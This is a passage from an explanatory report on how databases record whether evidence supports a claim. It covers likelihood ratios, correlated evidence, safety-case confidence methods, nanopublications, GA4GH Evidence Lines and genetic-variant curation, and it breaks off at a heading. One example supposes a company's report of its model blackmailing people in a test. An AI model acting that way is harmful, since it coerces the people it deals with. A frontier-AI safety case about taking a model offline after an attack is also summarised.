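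Suppose two teams test Sift independently, and each gets a result that is three times as likely if Sift is biased as if it isn't. If a reader starts with a 0.5 probability that Sift is biased, the two results raise the odds to 1 × 3 × 3, or 9 to 1, which is a probability of 0.90. The network has one arrow from the claim to each result.

Now suppose there was only one test, and the second item is a newspaper story that repeats its result. Once the report exists, the story is equally likely to appear whether or not Sift is biased, so it adds no evidence and the probability stays at 0.75. In the network, an arrow runs from the claim to the report and another from the report to the story. But if a curator links both items directly to the claim, the record looks the same as it would for two separate tests. In both cases, DF-QuAD would give 0.875 and multiplying the ratios would give 0.90. With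 ten retellings of one test, multiplying the ratios would give odds of 59,049 to 1.

Copying is fairly easy to spot. Evidence can also overlap when nobody has copied anything. Suppose the two teams ran separate tests but used the same set of made-up applications, and there is a 10% chance that a flaw in the set makes any program look biased. If there is no flaw, each test finds bias 5/9 of the time when Sift is biased and 1/9 of the time when it isn't. Each result alone still has a probability of 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, as before. The probability that *both* tests find bias is:

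- if the claim is true, 0.1 + 0.9 × (5/9)² = 0.378
- if the claim is false, 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² = 0.111

The combined likelihood ratio is 3.4, but it would have been 9 if the tests were independent. The reader's probability for the claim should therefore rise to 0.77, barely higher than after one test. A third team would help much more by writing new applications than by running the old ones again.

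Databases therefore need to record what pieces of evidence have in common, such as a data set, a test, a laboratory or the AI model tested. Some genetics databases use a cruder method and cap the total points from any one kind of evidence.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) uses a network to show how shared origins weaken a test. Programmers write software from a specification, and the "oracle" that decides whether the software passes comes from the same specification, so a mistake in it can make both the software and the oracle wrong. In the paper's example, whose numbers are not meant to be realistic, correct software passes 98.5% of the time and incorrect software passes 33% of the time, a likelihood ratio of only about 3. If the engineers insist on a specification they are confident they can test against, incorrect software passes only 13%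 of the time and the ratio rises to about 7.5.

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that no program can derive such a network from an ordinary argument diagram, because the diagram doesn't show what depends on what. Somebody who understands the evidence has to supply that information. A node with ten arrows pointing to it needs 1,024 probabilities. Shortcuts called noisy-OR and noisy-AND assume that the causes act separately, which reduces this to one weight for each arrow and one number for everything the network leaves out.

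Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimate that a Bayesian method with such shortcuts would take about 14 hours for an argument of about 350 nodes, and that a method using Dempster–Shafer theory, the older theory of belief behind subjective logic, would take 26 hours. They assumed, without timing anyone, that each judgement about evidence takes five minutes and each judgement about a reasoning step takes 30 seconds, and they let software fill in default values for four steps out of five. Five minutes seems short for a curator who has to read the study first.

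### Support does not pass along chains

Even if *a* supports *b* and *b* supports *c*, *a* may not support *c*. Suppose someone draws a card from a full pack of 52. "The card is black" supports "it is the ace of spades" because it doubles the probability from 1/52 to 1/26. "It is the ace of spades" supports "it is an ace" because it makes that certain. But "the card is black" doesn't support "it is an ace", because 2 of the 26 black cards are aces, the same proportion as 4 in 52.

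The effect can even reverse. "The card is black and isn't the ace of clubs" leaves 25 cards, one of which is the ace of spades. This evidence supports "it is the ace of spades" slightly more strongly than before, but it challenges "it is an ace", whose probability falls from 1/13 to 1/25.

Chains like this can easily arise in a database of AI risks. Suppose a company publishes a detailed report of its model blackmailing people in a test. The report supports "this company looks hard for faults", which supports "this company's models are safer than its rivals' models". But this doesn't establish that the report supports the last claim, since the report also describes one of the company's models blackmailing people.

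Support does pass along a chain when the evidence makes no further difference to how likely the last claim is once someone knows whether the middle claim is true. The card example doesn't meet this condition. If the card isn't the ace of spades, its colour still affects how likely it is to be an ace, because the other 25 black cards include one ace and the 26 red cards include two.

Even where the condition holds, support shrinks with every step. Suppose the evidence raises the probability of the middle claim from 0.5 to 0.75, and the last claim has a probability of 0.75 if the middle one is true and 0.25 if it is false. The probability of the last claim then rises only from 0.5 to 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. After another link of the same kind, the next claim would rise only from 0.5 to about 0.56.

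Methods for bipolar graphs usually ignore the condition. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex let support pass through any number of steps, which is correct for deductive support, because guarantees do pass along a chain. But in the card example only the second link is a guarantee. Being black is necessary for being the ace of spades, and being the ace of spades guarantees being an ace. DF-QuAD also handles this example badly. A reader who has seen that the card is black would give that statement a score of 1. Without link weights, the rule then gives both "it is the ace of spades" and "it is an ace" a score of 1, whatever their base scores. Lower weights reduce the error, but any positive weights leave some support where there should be none.

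It is safer for curators to judge evidence directly against each claim that matters, and for the software not to infer any links, although this takes more work. Readers can still follow a chain of links to see how an argument runs.

### Confidence in safety cases

Engineers have long faced this problem in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have required them for oil platforms and railways, among other things. A typical published example has a few hundred claims and evidence items, and whoever approves the system has to decide how much confidence the whole argument deserves.

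In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) tested twelve methods of calculating confidence in an assurance argument. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related ideas, and one used weighted averages. The researchers made extreme changes to the methods' own worked examples and checked whether the answers still made sense. They found counterexamples to nine methods. The other three had no worked example that they could adapt.

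In one counterexample, a system has 21 hazards (ways it could become dangerous), and there is decent evidence that the engineers have dealt with each. Graydon and Holloway replaced the evidence for one hazard with evidence that was almost certainly inadequate. Belief that the engineers had dealt with all the hazards fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, because the twenty good results masked the bad one. When they then relabelled nineteen of the well-handled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, belief dropped to 0.08.

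Curators often make similar choices. They can enter a paper with four experiments into a database as one evidence item or as four, and a method like this would give different answers depending on which they chose.

In another method, an objection that should have defeated the safety claim barely lowered confidence in it. When confidence that the engineers had found all the hazards fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%. In a third method, assessors had to say whether there was information on the competence of the people who compiled the list of hazards. An assessor could answer "yes" because the records showed that these people were incompetent, and the answer would still count in their favour. Scoring the answer this way treats evidence that only concerns the same subject as a claim as if it supported the claim.

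Graydon and Holloway also criticised three methods that score evidence without reference to a claim, since the same test may be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. Their counterexamples show that the methods can fail, but not how often they fail in ordinary use. They argue that the burden of proof is on those who propose a method, and they found little proof, the best being an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts.

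Bloomfield and Rushby, who devised the *Assurance 2.0* approach to safety cases, have since replied. They agree that most of the criticised methods are flawed, and they no longer recommend their own earlier rules for general use. Those rules multiplied the confidence in each part of an argument or added up the doubts, so a long argument always ended with very low confidence. In the new method, the calculation depends on how the parts relate to each other. The table shows the confidence calculated for a claim that rests on three parts with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

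| How the parts relate | Calculation | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The claim needs all three, and nobody knows how they are connected | Subtract all the doubts from 1 | 0.55 |
| The claim needs all three, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 0.61 |
| The claim needs all three, and each builds on the one before | Multiply, using 0.89 and 0.95 for the second and third given the earlier ones | 0.76 |
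| Each part covers a separate, equally important area | Take the average | 0.85 |
| All the parts remove the same doubts | Take the highest | 0.90 |
| Each part independently removes doubts about the whole claim | Multiply the doubts and subtract from 1 | 0.997 |

DF-QuAD uses the formula in the last row to combine supporters, so it assumes the evidence is independent even when it isn't. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that this matters most when confidence is low. Two parts with 49% confidence each give a combined 74% if they are independent, but the true figure could range from 49%, if they overlap completely, to 98%, if they don't overlap at all.

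One step in the new method looks doubtful. Bloomfield and Rushby take a claim for which testing alone gives 95% confidence and a separate analysis of the program gives 90%. If the two are independent, the combined figure is 99.5%. They then multiply this by their 90% confidence that the two are independent and get 89.5%. That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, which the reader would still have even if the two sources overlapped completely.

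Their main answer to Graydon and Holloway is that nobody should calculate anything until reviewers have checked the logic and settled every serious objection. A case with one badly handled hazard would fail that check, so good results elsewhere could not make up for it. They call the example of relabelled hazards contrived because a sensible argument divides into natural parts. They also argue that if someone splits a test into ten smaller ones, each deserves less confidence.

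This is a fair defence of a method for safety cases, but it is little help for a public database, which has to record unsettled objections and conflicting studies. The database's evidence also doesn't divide into natural parts, because it comes in whatever units researchers publish.

AI safety cases have the same arithmetic problems. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies the two older Assurance 2.0 rules to a small part of an argument about hacking. The claim is that a company would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. This depends on the company detecting the attack within one day, updating the safety case within the next five days and switching off the model within one more day. With illustrative confidences of 48%, 81% and 56% in these steps, multiplying gives 22% confidence in the claim. The other rule adds the doubts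 and subtracts the total from 100%, which gives −15%, rounded up to zero.

To reach 95% confidence in the claim, each of the seven judgements behind the three steps would need about 99.3% confidence. The paper describes this as extremely difficult for AI, and the full safety case would contain many more judgements. Adding a necessary claim also lowers the overall confidence unless that claim is certain, so a more thorough case can score worse than a careless one. Bloomfield and Rushby later reworked the example and found that multiplying is correct here because each step depends on the success of the one before, so the low result follows correctly from the individual confidences.

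The paper proposes getting those confidences from a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates and revise them over several rounds. Language models take the place of the experts, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce and inspect. But models that learned from much the same text may share the same mistakes, in which case agreement among ten models would be little stronger evidence than one model's estimate.

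## How published data models write the link

A data model specifies which fields a record has, which ones a curator must fill in and which values each field allows. Several published models cover links between evidence and claims. Most come from biomedicine, where curators have far more papers than they can read. If a model has no place to record doubt about a link, a curator who is unsure has to guess or leave the link out.

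### Typed links

The simplest model links an evidence item to a claim with a word for their relation, as in "Sift test, supports, Sift is biased". Programmers call this a triple. It is the basic unit of RDF, a standard format for data on the web.

The Citation Typing Ontology (CiTO) provides terms for the middle of the triple. According to Balseiro's *Nanoarguments*, CiTO's terms fall into four groups: positive ("supports", "confirms"), negative ("disputes", "refutes"), neutral ("discusses", "reviews") and factual ("uses data from"). Another term, "qualifies", is for a statement that puts conditions or restrictions on another. CiTO's designers mainly intended it for citations between whole publications, but people also use it to link single statements.

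"Discusses" would suit the newspaper story about the supermarket chain buying Sift. But Patel, the curator, might also choose it for the Sift report whose summary and results table disagree, and readers couldn't tell the two cases apart. A plain triple also has no identifier, so nobody can attach an objection or a date to it. CiTO offers a separate "citation" record that can have its own identifier and names the two works and the relation between them.

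Discourse graphs, which some researchers use for notes on the literature, record questions as well as claims and evidence. In a common version, evidence can support or oppose a claim, or "inform" a question. An "inform" link doesn't record support or opposition, so Patel could link the contradictory report to the question "Does Sift treat women fairly?" and wait for the testers' reply before linking it to a claim. Until then, someone who looks up only the claim won't find the report.

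Sometimes a claim is too vague for any label to be right. Cristina-Iulia Bucur and colleagues proposed a "super-pattern" for formal claims, with slots for a context, a subject, a qualifier, a relation and an object. For the alignment-training claim, the context might be language models, the subject alignment training, the relation "affects" and the object behaviour in unlike situations. The qualifier would have to be a term such as "sometimes" or "mostly", and the labels in the earlier comparison of wordings depended on that choice. The pattern has no slot for evidence, but filling it in clarifies what the evidence has to show.

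### Nanopublications and micropublications

A nanopublication is a small data record that people can cite separately. It has three main parts, which Menotti, Marchesin and colleagues, in *Provenance-Driven Nanopublications*, illustrate with a record from cancer research:

- The *assertion* is that the gene ANP32A is a tumour suppressor in pancreatic cancer.
- The *provenance* shows that a program produced this assertion automatically and that it comes from CoreKB, a database of facts extracted from research articles.
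- The *publication information* shows who published the record, when and under what licence.

This kind of provenance shows where a statement came from, but not how good the evidence for it is. An earlier version of the nanopublication format had a part named "Support", but Clark, Ciccarese and Goble (2014), in *Micropublications*, complained that it held descriptive terms for filtering large collections, such as cell type and species, rather than evidence. They considered nanopublications adequate for settled facts. For example, "Mosquitoes transmit malaria" needs no evidence today, but a scientist in the late nineteenth century would have wanted to see the experiments. Most claims about AI risk are still unsettled, so readers need to see the evidence for them.

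Clark and colleagues proposed the micropublication, which can be as small as a statement and the name of whoever made it, or as large as a whole argument with data, methods, citations and challenges, all joined by links that mean "supports" or "challenges". Statements stay in ordinary language because scientists nearly always hedge their claims, and translating them into formal code could lose the hedges.

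Their main example is a paper reporting that the drug rapamycin slowed Alzheimer's disease in specially bred mice. The paper cited an earlier article to show that these mice are a good model of the human disease. When Clark and colleagues traced the citation to a particular claim in that article, they found the claim was about a line of mice called J6, but the rapamycin experiments had used another line, J20. A link between the two papers as wholes would have hidden this mismatch.

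The model also lets outsiders publish links. A review article warned that such mice tend to have low body temperatures. They can become hypothermic in a water maze used to test memory, and hypothermia can itself cause amnesia. The review did not mention the rapamycin paper, which had used that maze. A curator who notices the conflict can publish the challenge as a new micropublication under their own name, so readers will not attribute it to the review.

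Two of the model's rules are risky. The first treats support as transitive, so it passes along a chain of any length, which fails in cases like the black card and the ace. The second treats anything that challenges a supporting item as a challenge to the claim as well. Under this rule, the problem with the water maze counts against the claim that rapamycin helps, although it is only an undercutter. The model has separate names for direct and indirect challenges, so software could treat them differently. However, it records only support and challenge, with no strength or label confidence. Because an author's name counts as weak support, every claim starts with at least one supporting item.

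### The Evidence Line

The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), which develops standards for sharing genetic data, represents the link between evidence and a claim as a record with its own fields. This record, called an *Evidence Line*, is an argument for or against the claim, based on one or more evidence items that a curator has assessed together. For example, data on how common a variant of the gene BRCA2 is in the population might give moderate support to the claim that the variant causes breast cancer.

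| Field | Required? | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Yes | The words "EvidenceLine" |
| Direction | Yes | "Supports", "disputes" or "neutral" |
| Target proposition | No | The claim against which the curator judged the evidence |
| Evidence items | No | The results, data or earlier statements that the curator assessed |
| Strength | No | A term such as "moderate" |
| Score | No | A number for the strength |
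| Outcome | No | A term that sums up direction and strength |
| Contributions | No | Who created, changed or checked the record |
| Specified by | No | The method or guideline behind the judgement |
| Reported in | No | A document that contains the judgement |
| Identifier, name, aliases | No | Ways to refer to the record |
| Description | No | Free text |
| Extensions | No | Any fields that a database wants to add |

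The target proposition solves the problem of reworded claims if curators fill it in. GA4GH lets them omit it when the Evidence Line belongs to a statement with the same proposition, but omitting it brings the problem back.

Direction is the only required field apart from the type, so a record could be formally valid if it contained the word "supports" but no claim or evidence. A more practical problem is that Patel cannot leave the direction blank. "Neutral" would make the contradictory Sift report look irrelevant, and either of the other two values would be a guess. The strength field doesn't help, because its meaning depends on the direction. "Strong" means strong support in one record and strong evidence against the claim in another, so Patel cannot enter "strong, but I don't know which way".

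Curators can use the field for evidence items to choose how finely to divide the evidence. A paper about a genetic variant might show both that the variant and the disease occur together in families and that the patients have symptoms typical of faults in that gene. Under one set of medical guidelines, these are two arguments and would need two Evidence Lines, whereas curators of the cancer database CIViC assess everything in the paper together. Grouping evidence into lines could prevent some double counting, since GA4GH defines an Evidence Line as an *independent* argument. Two tests of Sift that used the same made-up applications would belong in one line, though curators have to notice the overlap themselves.

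None of the fields records how confident a curator is in the label. The closest field is in a closely related draft, the *Evidence Line* of the Scientific Evidence and Provenance Information Ontology (SEPIO). SEPIO has a field for "information quality", meaning how rigorously someone produced the information. An Evidence Line is itself information, so a curator could use this field to rate the care behind their own judgement. That rating would not record confidence, because a curator can read a confusing report carefully and still be unsure whether it supports or challenges the claim.

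In the SEPIO draft, direction is optional. Patel could leave it blank, but readers wouldn't know whether Patel had tried to judge the report. A database could also add a label-confidence field as an extension, but according to the draft, other systems are not expected to understand extensions unless the people exchanging the data have agreed on them first.

For simpler data, GA4GH provides a shortcut called "hasEvidence", which links an item directly to a statement without an Evidence Line. The guidance describes it as a link to information used as evidence *supporting* a statement, and other software would probably read it that way. This makes it a poor fit for doubtful cases, even though it has no direction field.

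### Nanoarguments

Nanoarguments, a 2026 specification for publishing scholarly discussions as nanopublications, goes back to the typed link. Each contribution is a statement with its own identifier, and a relation links it directly to the claim it responds to. Balseiro chose this design so that software can find everything that supports or disputes a claim in one step. The specification recommends the CiTO relations "supports", "disputes", "extends", "agrees with" and "qualifies".

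In this model, "supports" means that a contribution argues for a claim, whether or not it makes the claim more probable. A press release that calls an AI model safe argues for the claim that the model is safe, but it may give readers almost no reason to believe it. A database that copied such links into Evidence Lines would record people's opinions as evidence.

The specification's worked example shows how hard the labels are to apply. The discussion starts with the claim that people with certain profiles of gut bacteria respond more strongly to mRNA vaccines. One participant advises caution about inferring causes without intervention studies, and this reply is labelled "qualifies". Another suggests that diet could explain the correlation, and this reply is labelled "disputes". Both object to a causal reading of the data, and the original claim could be true even if diet explains the pattern.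 A third reply, labelled "supports", only calls the data "compelling". If these are the data that the first participant cited, the discussion has two entries in favour of the claim but only one study.

Balseiro leaves aggregation to future work, including grouping evidence, grading support, resolving conflicts and recognising when two people have made the same claim. This is sensible because such calculations easily go wrong, although a website already aggregates evidence when it shows "1 supports, 1 disputes" beside a claim.

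Patel could record doubt about a link in several places, including a further contribution. For example, Patel could publish "the report supports the claim", then publish a caveat about the results table and link it to the first contribution with "qualifies". A search for supporting evidence would still find the first contribution, with or without the caveat.

A proposed relation called "tests" seems better. It links a study to the hypothesis it investigates without stating the result, so Patel could truthfully enter "the report tests the claim". The newspaper story would not qualify, since it tests nothing. However, "tests" would also fit a study with a clear result that nobody has labelled yet.

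Patel could also use an annotation, a separate record for information about a connection that a direct link can't hold. An annotation could record "I am 70% sure that this is support", but the specification has no term for this, so Patel would have to invent one. Balseiro also points out that software that needs only the discussion can ignore annotations, in which case it would display "supports" without the 70%.

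The specification allows two larger extensions, SEPIO and the Argument Model Ontology. SEPIO adds graded support and conflicting lines of evidence, but still doesn't record confidence in the label. The Argument Model Ontology, which follows Toulmin's model, has qualifiers such as "possibly", but they apply to the claim, not to the label. Readers can't tell from "Sift is possibly biased" that Patel found the report confusing.

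*Describing a piece of evidence* (Kuhn, 2026) presents a form for the nanopublication network that covers only the evidence item. The form requires a short name, a title and the study that produced the result, and has optional fields for a description, the kind of evidence and a document. It has no field for direction or strength, which is reasonable because both depend on the claim. The curator has to link the evidence to the claim elsewhere, without guidance from the form.

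### A fourth part for conflicting sources

A standard nanopublication attributes its assertion to one source, which is awkward when, for example, ten papers support a claim about a gene and two contradict it. *Extending Nanopublications with Knowledge Provenance for Multi-Source Scientific Assertions* (Giachelle, Marchesin and colleagues, 2025) proposed adding a fourth part, and a longer paper by the same group at the University of Padua developed the idea. The new part lists the sentences that support the assertion and those that conflict with it. It can also hold a probability that the assertion is true.

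The group published 197,511 assertions about genes and cancer in this format. It marked 41,339 of them as unreliable because the evidence conflicted. It left out more than 33,000 others with insufficient evidence, judging that they would tell readers little. People who use only the published set therefore can't distinguish those from assertions that nobody has examined.

The record for ANP32A lists three supporting sentences and one conflicting sentence, and gives the assertion a probability of 0.75. The conflicting sentence reports that the gene's protein slows the growth of pancreatic cancer cells and makes them resistant to the drug gemcitabine. One supporting sentence also reports slower growth, and another also reports resistance to gemcitabine. One would expect a tumour suppressor to slow growth, so the "conflicting" label looks doubtful. The 0.75 applies to the whole assertion, and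 the record has no field for the program's confidence in the label.

Other people or programs can add their own probabilities for an assertion. Menotti and colleagues tried this with three language models. For an assertion about ANP32A, two models gave 0.1 and the third gave 0.8, while the assertion was rated highly reliable in the human check. The researchers also calculated a "crowd" score by multiplying each model's probability by that model's estimated accuracy and averaging the three products. The accuracies were 0.75, 0.58 and 0.76, so the score cannot exceed 0.70 even if all three models give a probability of 1. This method treats doubt about the assessors as evidence against the claim. It would make more sense for an unreliable assessor's opinion to leave the reader closer to their starting probability.

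### One judgement in three models

The alignment-training example shows which information the main data models keep and which they lose. The claim is worded "Alignment training usually changes a model's behaviour in situations unlike those it was trained on", and the evidence is Anthropic's experiments from May 2026, in which one method carried over to other situations and another did not. Suppose Patel judges that the experiments weakly support the claim, but is only 60% sure that "supports" is the right direction.

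As a typed link, the judgement is a single line:

```
May experiments | supports | claim 17
```

A reader would see the same line if the experiments had settled the question, because it omits the strength, the 60%, Patel's name and the date. The wording stays accurate only if nobody edits claim 17.

An Evidence Line, in simplified notation, holds more:

```
type:               EvidenceLine
target proposition: Alignment training usually changes a model's
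                    behaviour in situations unlike those it was trained on
evidence items:     results of advice training;
                    results of training on cases like the test
direction:          supports
strength:           weak
contributions:      R. Patel, 4 December 2026
```

This keeps everything except the 60%. Patel could instead create two Evidence Lines, one recording that advice training supports the claim and the other that training on cases like the test disputes it. That would make each direction clearer, but the evidence would wrongly look evenly split.

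A nanopublication can contain the typed link as its assertion:

```
assertion:               May experiments | supports | claim 17
provenance:              judgement by R. Patel, from the May paper
publication information: published by R. Patel, 4 December 2026
```

Readers can now see that Patel, not the researchers, decided that the experiments support the claim, provided Patel filled in the provenance correctly. Nanopublications allow one person to publish another's assertion, so if Patel named the researchers as the source, they would appear to have made the judgement. The strength and the 60% are missing again.

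The nanopublication has another advantage if claim 17 is also a nanopublication. *A Robust Decentralized Infrastructure for Trust-Aware Open Knowledge Sharing* (2026) describes a network that calculates each record's identifier from its contents. Changing a record would change its identifier, so people correct a record by retracting it or publishing a replacement. If an editor rewords claim 17, the new version gets a new identifier and Patel's link still points to the old version.

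The same network calculates trust scores for the people and programs that publish records. A small group of trusted publishers shares a fixed amount of trust and passes some of it on to those it endorses, who can do the same. The scores don't measure confidence in a label. A high score for Patel would mean that trusted people vouch for Patel, who may still be only 60% sure about this link.

| Information | Typed link | Evidence Line | Nanopublication of the link |
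|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Yes | Yes, required | Yes |
| Strength | No | Optional | No standard field |
| Label confidence | No | No | No standard field |
| Wording of the claim | Only if nobody edits the claim | Optional | Yes, if the claim is a nanopublication |
| Who judged it | No | Optional | Yes, if the provenance is correct |
| Something to attach an objection to | No | Yes, if it has an identifier | Yes |

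A database can also combine the models by putting an Evidence Line inside a nanopublication. This combination could record everything in the table except label confidence, which would still need a field that other systems are unlikely to recognize.

In the format with the fourth part, the alignment claim would be the assertion, with the May experiments under "supported by" and the December statement from Anthropic's interpretability team under "conflicting with". Readers would see both sources together, which none of the three encodings above allows. But the single probability would belong to the claim, so the record would not show how strong either source is or how sure Patel was about its direction.

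### Detail and labour

Nanoarguments, a new specification, returns to the typed link instead of using a richer record because, according to Balseiro, SEPIO's structure is more complex than most of the intended uses need. Clark and colleagues had already observed that scientists have little incentive to put their claims into a formal language, since their careers depend on publishing their claims. Earlier experiments with structured abstracts had faltered, and the software for writing them was poor.

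In practice, programs produce many nanopublications. In May 2026, one public registry in the nanopublication network held 79,672 records. *A Robust Decentralized Infrastructure for Trust-Aware Open Knowledge Sharing* reports that a single program had signed about 41% of those with a recognised signer, and that the ten most active signers accounted for about 87%. The Padua group's assertions also came from a program. CoreKB draws on 1,037,845 sentences. A person spending 30 seconds on each would need about 8,600 hours, or more than four years of full-time work.

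Databases of AI risk are much smaller. Suppose a catalogue of 1,700 risks had three support links for each risk, and a curator took five minutes to judge each link after reading the source. The judging would take 425 hours. Recording label confidence at ten seconds per link would add only about 14 hours. Time is therefore a weak argument against recording it, since a curator who has just chosen a direction already knows whether the choice was difficult. Recording strength takes longer because the curator has to estimate at least a rough likelihood ratio.

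Reading the sources is probably much more work than filling in the form, and none of the models reduces it. More fields could even lead curators with a quota of links to skim the sources to leave time for the form. Making every field optional avoids that pressure, but readers then have to guess what a blank means.

Until the standards include label confidence, the easiest place to record doubt in an Evidence Line is the free-text description. Patel could write "direction uncertain: one method carried over and another did not". People who open the record would understand this, but a program that counts supporting links would still count the experiments as support.

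## Databases in use: medicine and scientific literature

Cancer researchers have used CIViC, a free public database, for about a decade to label by hand whether evidence supports a claim. The claims concern what variants, which are changes in a gene, mean for patients, such as whether tumours with a particular variant respond to a particular drug. By 2022 the database had more than 300 contributors and covered over 3,200 variants, according to *CIViCdb 2022*.

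### CIViC's two directions

A CIViC entry summarises one finding from one publication. *Standard operating procedure for curation and clinical interpretation of variants in cancer* (Danos, Krysiak and colleagues, 2019) describes three required fields that other databases often merge. The direction is "Supports" or "Does not support". The level, from A to E, shows the kind of study, from associations that doctors accept down to indirect inferences. One to five stars show the curator's confidence in the quality of the evidence. The stars apply to a single conclusion, so a weak secondary result from an excellent trial gets few stars. A database of AI risk claims could likewise rate each result separately when a paper reports several experiments.

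The direction field is cruder than the other two. CIViC's *Direction* gives "Does not support" a different meaning for different kinds of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | What "Does not support" covers |
|---|---|
| Drug response | The study doesn't support an effect of the variant on response, or was inconclusive |
| Diagnosis or prognosis | The study doesn't support the association |
| Inherited risk of cancer | The evidence supports the view that the variant is harmless |

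Suppose that in one trial, 400 patients with a variant take a drug and do no better than patients without the variant. In another, six patients take it and the results are too scattered to interpret. The first trial challenges the claim that the variant makes the drug work better, and the second has almost no bearing on it. CIViC could record both as "Does not support" and give both level B, which usually requires more than five patients. CIViC's star ratings don't reliably distinguish the two trials, because a low rating could also mean a badly run trial with a clear negative result.

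Each entry has a short written statement that should give the number of patients and the main statistics. A reader can usually work out from it what happened, but a program that counts labels can't. To separate the two meanings now, somebody would have to reread every such entry. *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* uses finer labels, with separate ones for a source that contradicts a statement, one that fails to substantiate it and one that is irrelevant.

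CIViC also scores each variant by multiplying each entry's stars by a value for its level (10 for A, 5 for B, 3 for C, 1 for D and 0.5 for E) and adding up the results. A four-star study at level B earns 20 points whether it supports or opposes a claim, so one such study on each side gives a total of 40, the same as two in favour. Danos and colleagues describe the score as a measure of how much curation a variant has received, and warn that it does not reflect conflicting evidence. A reader who sorts variants by score could still easily mistake it for strength of support.

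Counting the "Supports" labels wouldn't be much better, because curators choose which papers to enter. *Adapting crowdsourced clinical cancer curation in CIViC* explains that a variant's entries don't have to represent the field. Curators write overall conclusions in a separate record, called an assertion, once there are enough good entries to summarise what the field knows.

### Fixed strengths for genetic evidence

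Laboratories that test for inherited diseases must decide whether a patient's genetic variant is pathogenic (disease-causing) or benign. Many follow rules that the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) published in 2015. The rules list 28 criteria, each covering one type of evidence and assigned a default strength. For example, the criterion PM2 concerns how common a variant is in the population and counts as moderate evidence. A curator decides whether the variant meets the criterion and can adjust the strength if the data are unusually good or poor.

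GA4GH's *ACMG 2015 Aligned Profiles* record decisions about whether a genetic variant meets a criterion as Evidence Lines. If the variant meets a criterion for pathogenicity, the direction is "supports", and if it meets one for harmlessness, the direction is "disputes". If it doesn't meet the criterion, the direction is "none", which could mean either that good data fell short of the criterion or that there were hardly any data.

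The strengths correspond to likelihood ratios, which Laner (2026) lists, and teaching slides from the Mayo Clinic (2026) give the matching points.

| Strength | Likelihood ratio | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 2.08 | 1 |
| Moderate | 4.33 | 2 |
| Strong | 18.7 | 4 |
| Very strong | 350 | 8 |

Each point multiplies the odds that a variant is pathogenic by 2.08, so adding points is equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios. Evidence that a variant is harmless earns negative points. A variant needs 6 points to be "likely pathogenic" and 10 to be "pathogenic". Six points multiply the odds by about 81, enough to raise a probability from 10% to 90%.

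The two sets of slides use different cut-offs for harmless variants. "Benign" begins at −6 points in the Mayo Clinic's slides and at −4 in Laner's, so a variant with −5 points would be "benign" only under Laner's, even with the same evidence. Each label therefore needs to include the version of the rules used to assign it.

### Conflicts in ClinVar

Laboratories send their classifications of genetic variants to ClinVar, a public archive. If they disagree about a variant, ClinVar marks it as having conflicting interpretations and lists the classifications they submitted. Until 2018, any difference between the five classes (pathogenic, likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign) counted as a conflict. ClinVar no longer counts a difference between "likely pathogenic" and "pathogenic", or between "likely benign" and "benign", as a conflict.

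Lazareva, Barbitoff and colleagues (2024), in *Major Causes of Conflicting Interpretations of Variant Pathogenicity in Rare Disease*, examined about 2.3 million variants recorded between April 2018 and April 2024. Of these, 131,092 (5.7%) had conflicting interpretations at some point. Laboratories had resolved 13,528 of the conflicts (about 10%) by the end of the period, but many conflicts were recent, so this isn't the share that will eventually be resolved. Of the resolved variants, 58% ended up as "benign/likely benign" or "likely benign".

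Most of the conflicts involved "uncertain significance". In these, one laboratory had reached a conclusion and another had not, which is a much milder disagreement than one between "pathogenic" and "benign". A database of AI claims would also exaggerate disagreement if it showed an undecided curator as contradicting one who had decided.

ClinVar's structured data don't help much in finding out why laboratories disagree. The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), which develops standards for judging variants, shows in *Evidence Lines* that these data include Evidence Lines for some classifications of variants in tumours but none for inherited variants. Lazareva and colleagues call for laboratories to publish the evidence behind their classifications.

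### Capped points

A fourth version of the ACMG rules is in preparation, and ClinGen's *SVCv4 Pilot Calculator* still carries a warning against clinical use. ClinGen's draft *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile* arranges the evidence as a tree. At each branch, the software adds the points from the smaller branches, caps the total, and rounds fractions down.

The worked example concerns a variant that may cause hearing loss. Patients with one copy of the variant contribute 2.5 points, and patients in whom it is a new mutation rather than inherited contribute 3.0. These add up to 5.5, but this branch is limited to 5.0. The example doesn't clearly show the effect of the limit, because rounding down would also give 5.0. The overall total is also puzzling, because the three main branches have 9, 4 and 7 points, which makes 20, yet the final score is 16. The numbers would add up if the 9 already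 included the 4, in which case the diagram shows the same points twice.

A cap limits the damage from overcounting but doesn't detect it. With a cap of five points, patient reports in this branch can multiply the odds by at most about 39, even if there are a hundred of them. But if two laboratories unknowingly report the same patient and each report earns 2 points, the total of 4 is still under the cap, and the odds rise by a factor of 18.7 instead of 4.33. The cap can also discard good evidence when there really are many independent patients.

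In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues tested the draft standards by having about 26 curators classify each of 30 variants. With the classes merged into pathogenic, uncertain and benign, agreement was above 90% for 28 of the variants. The organisers supplied the evidence, so the result shows that specialists can apply the rules consistently, but not that they would find the same studies.

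The organisers also asked curators whether they agreed with the classification that the rules produced. For one variant, every curator arrived at "likely benign", but 42% of them disagreed with it, which the matching classifications alone would not have shown. The result rested on a single negative point from predictive data. If a variant starts with a 10% chance of being pathogenic, one negative point lowers that to about 5%. "Likely benign" is then literally true, but mostly because of the starting probability.

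### scite's three labels

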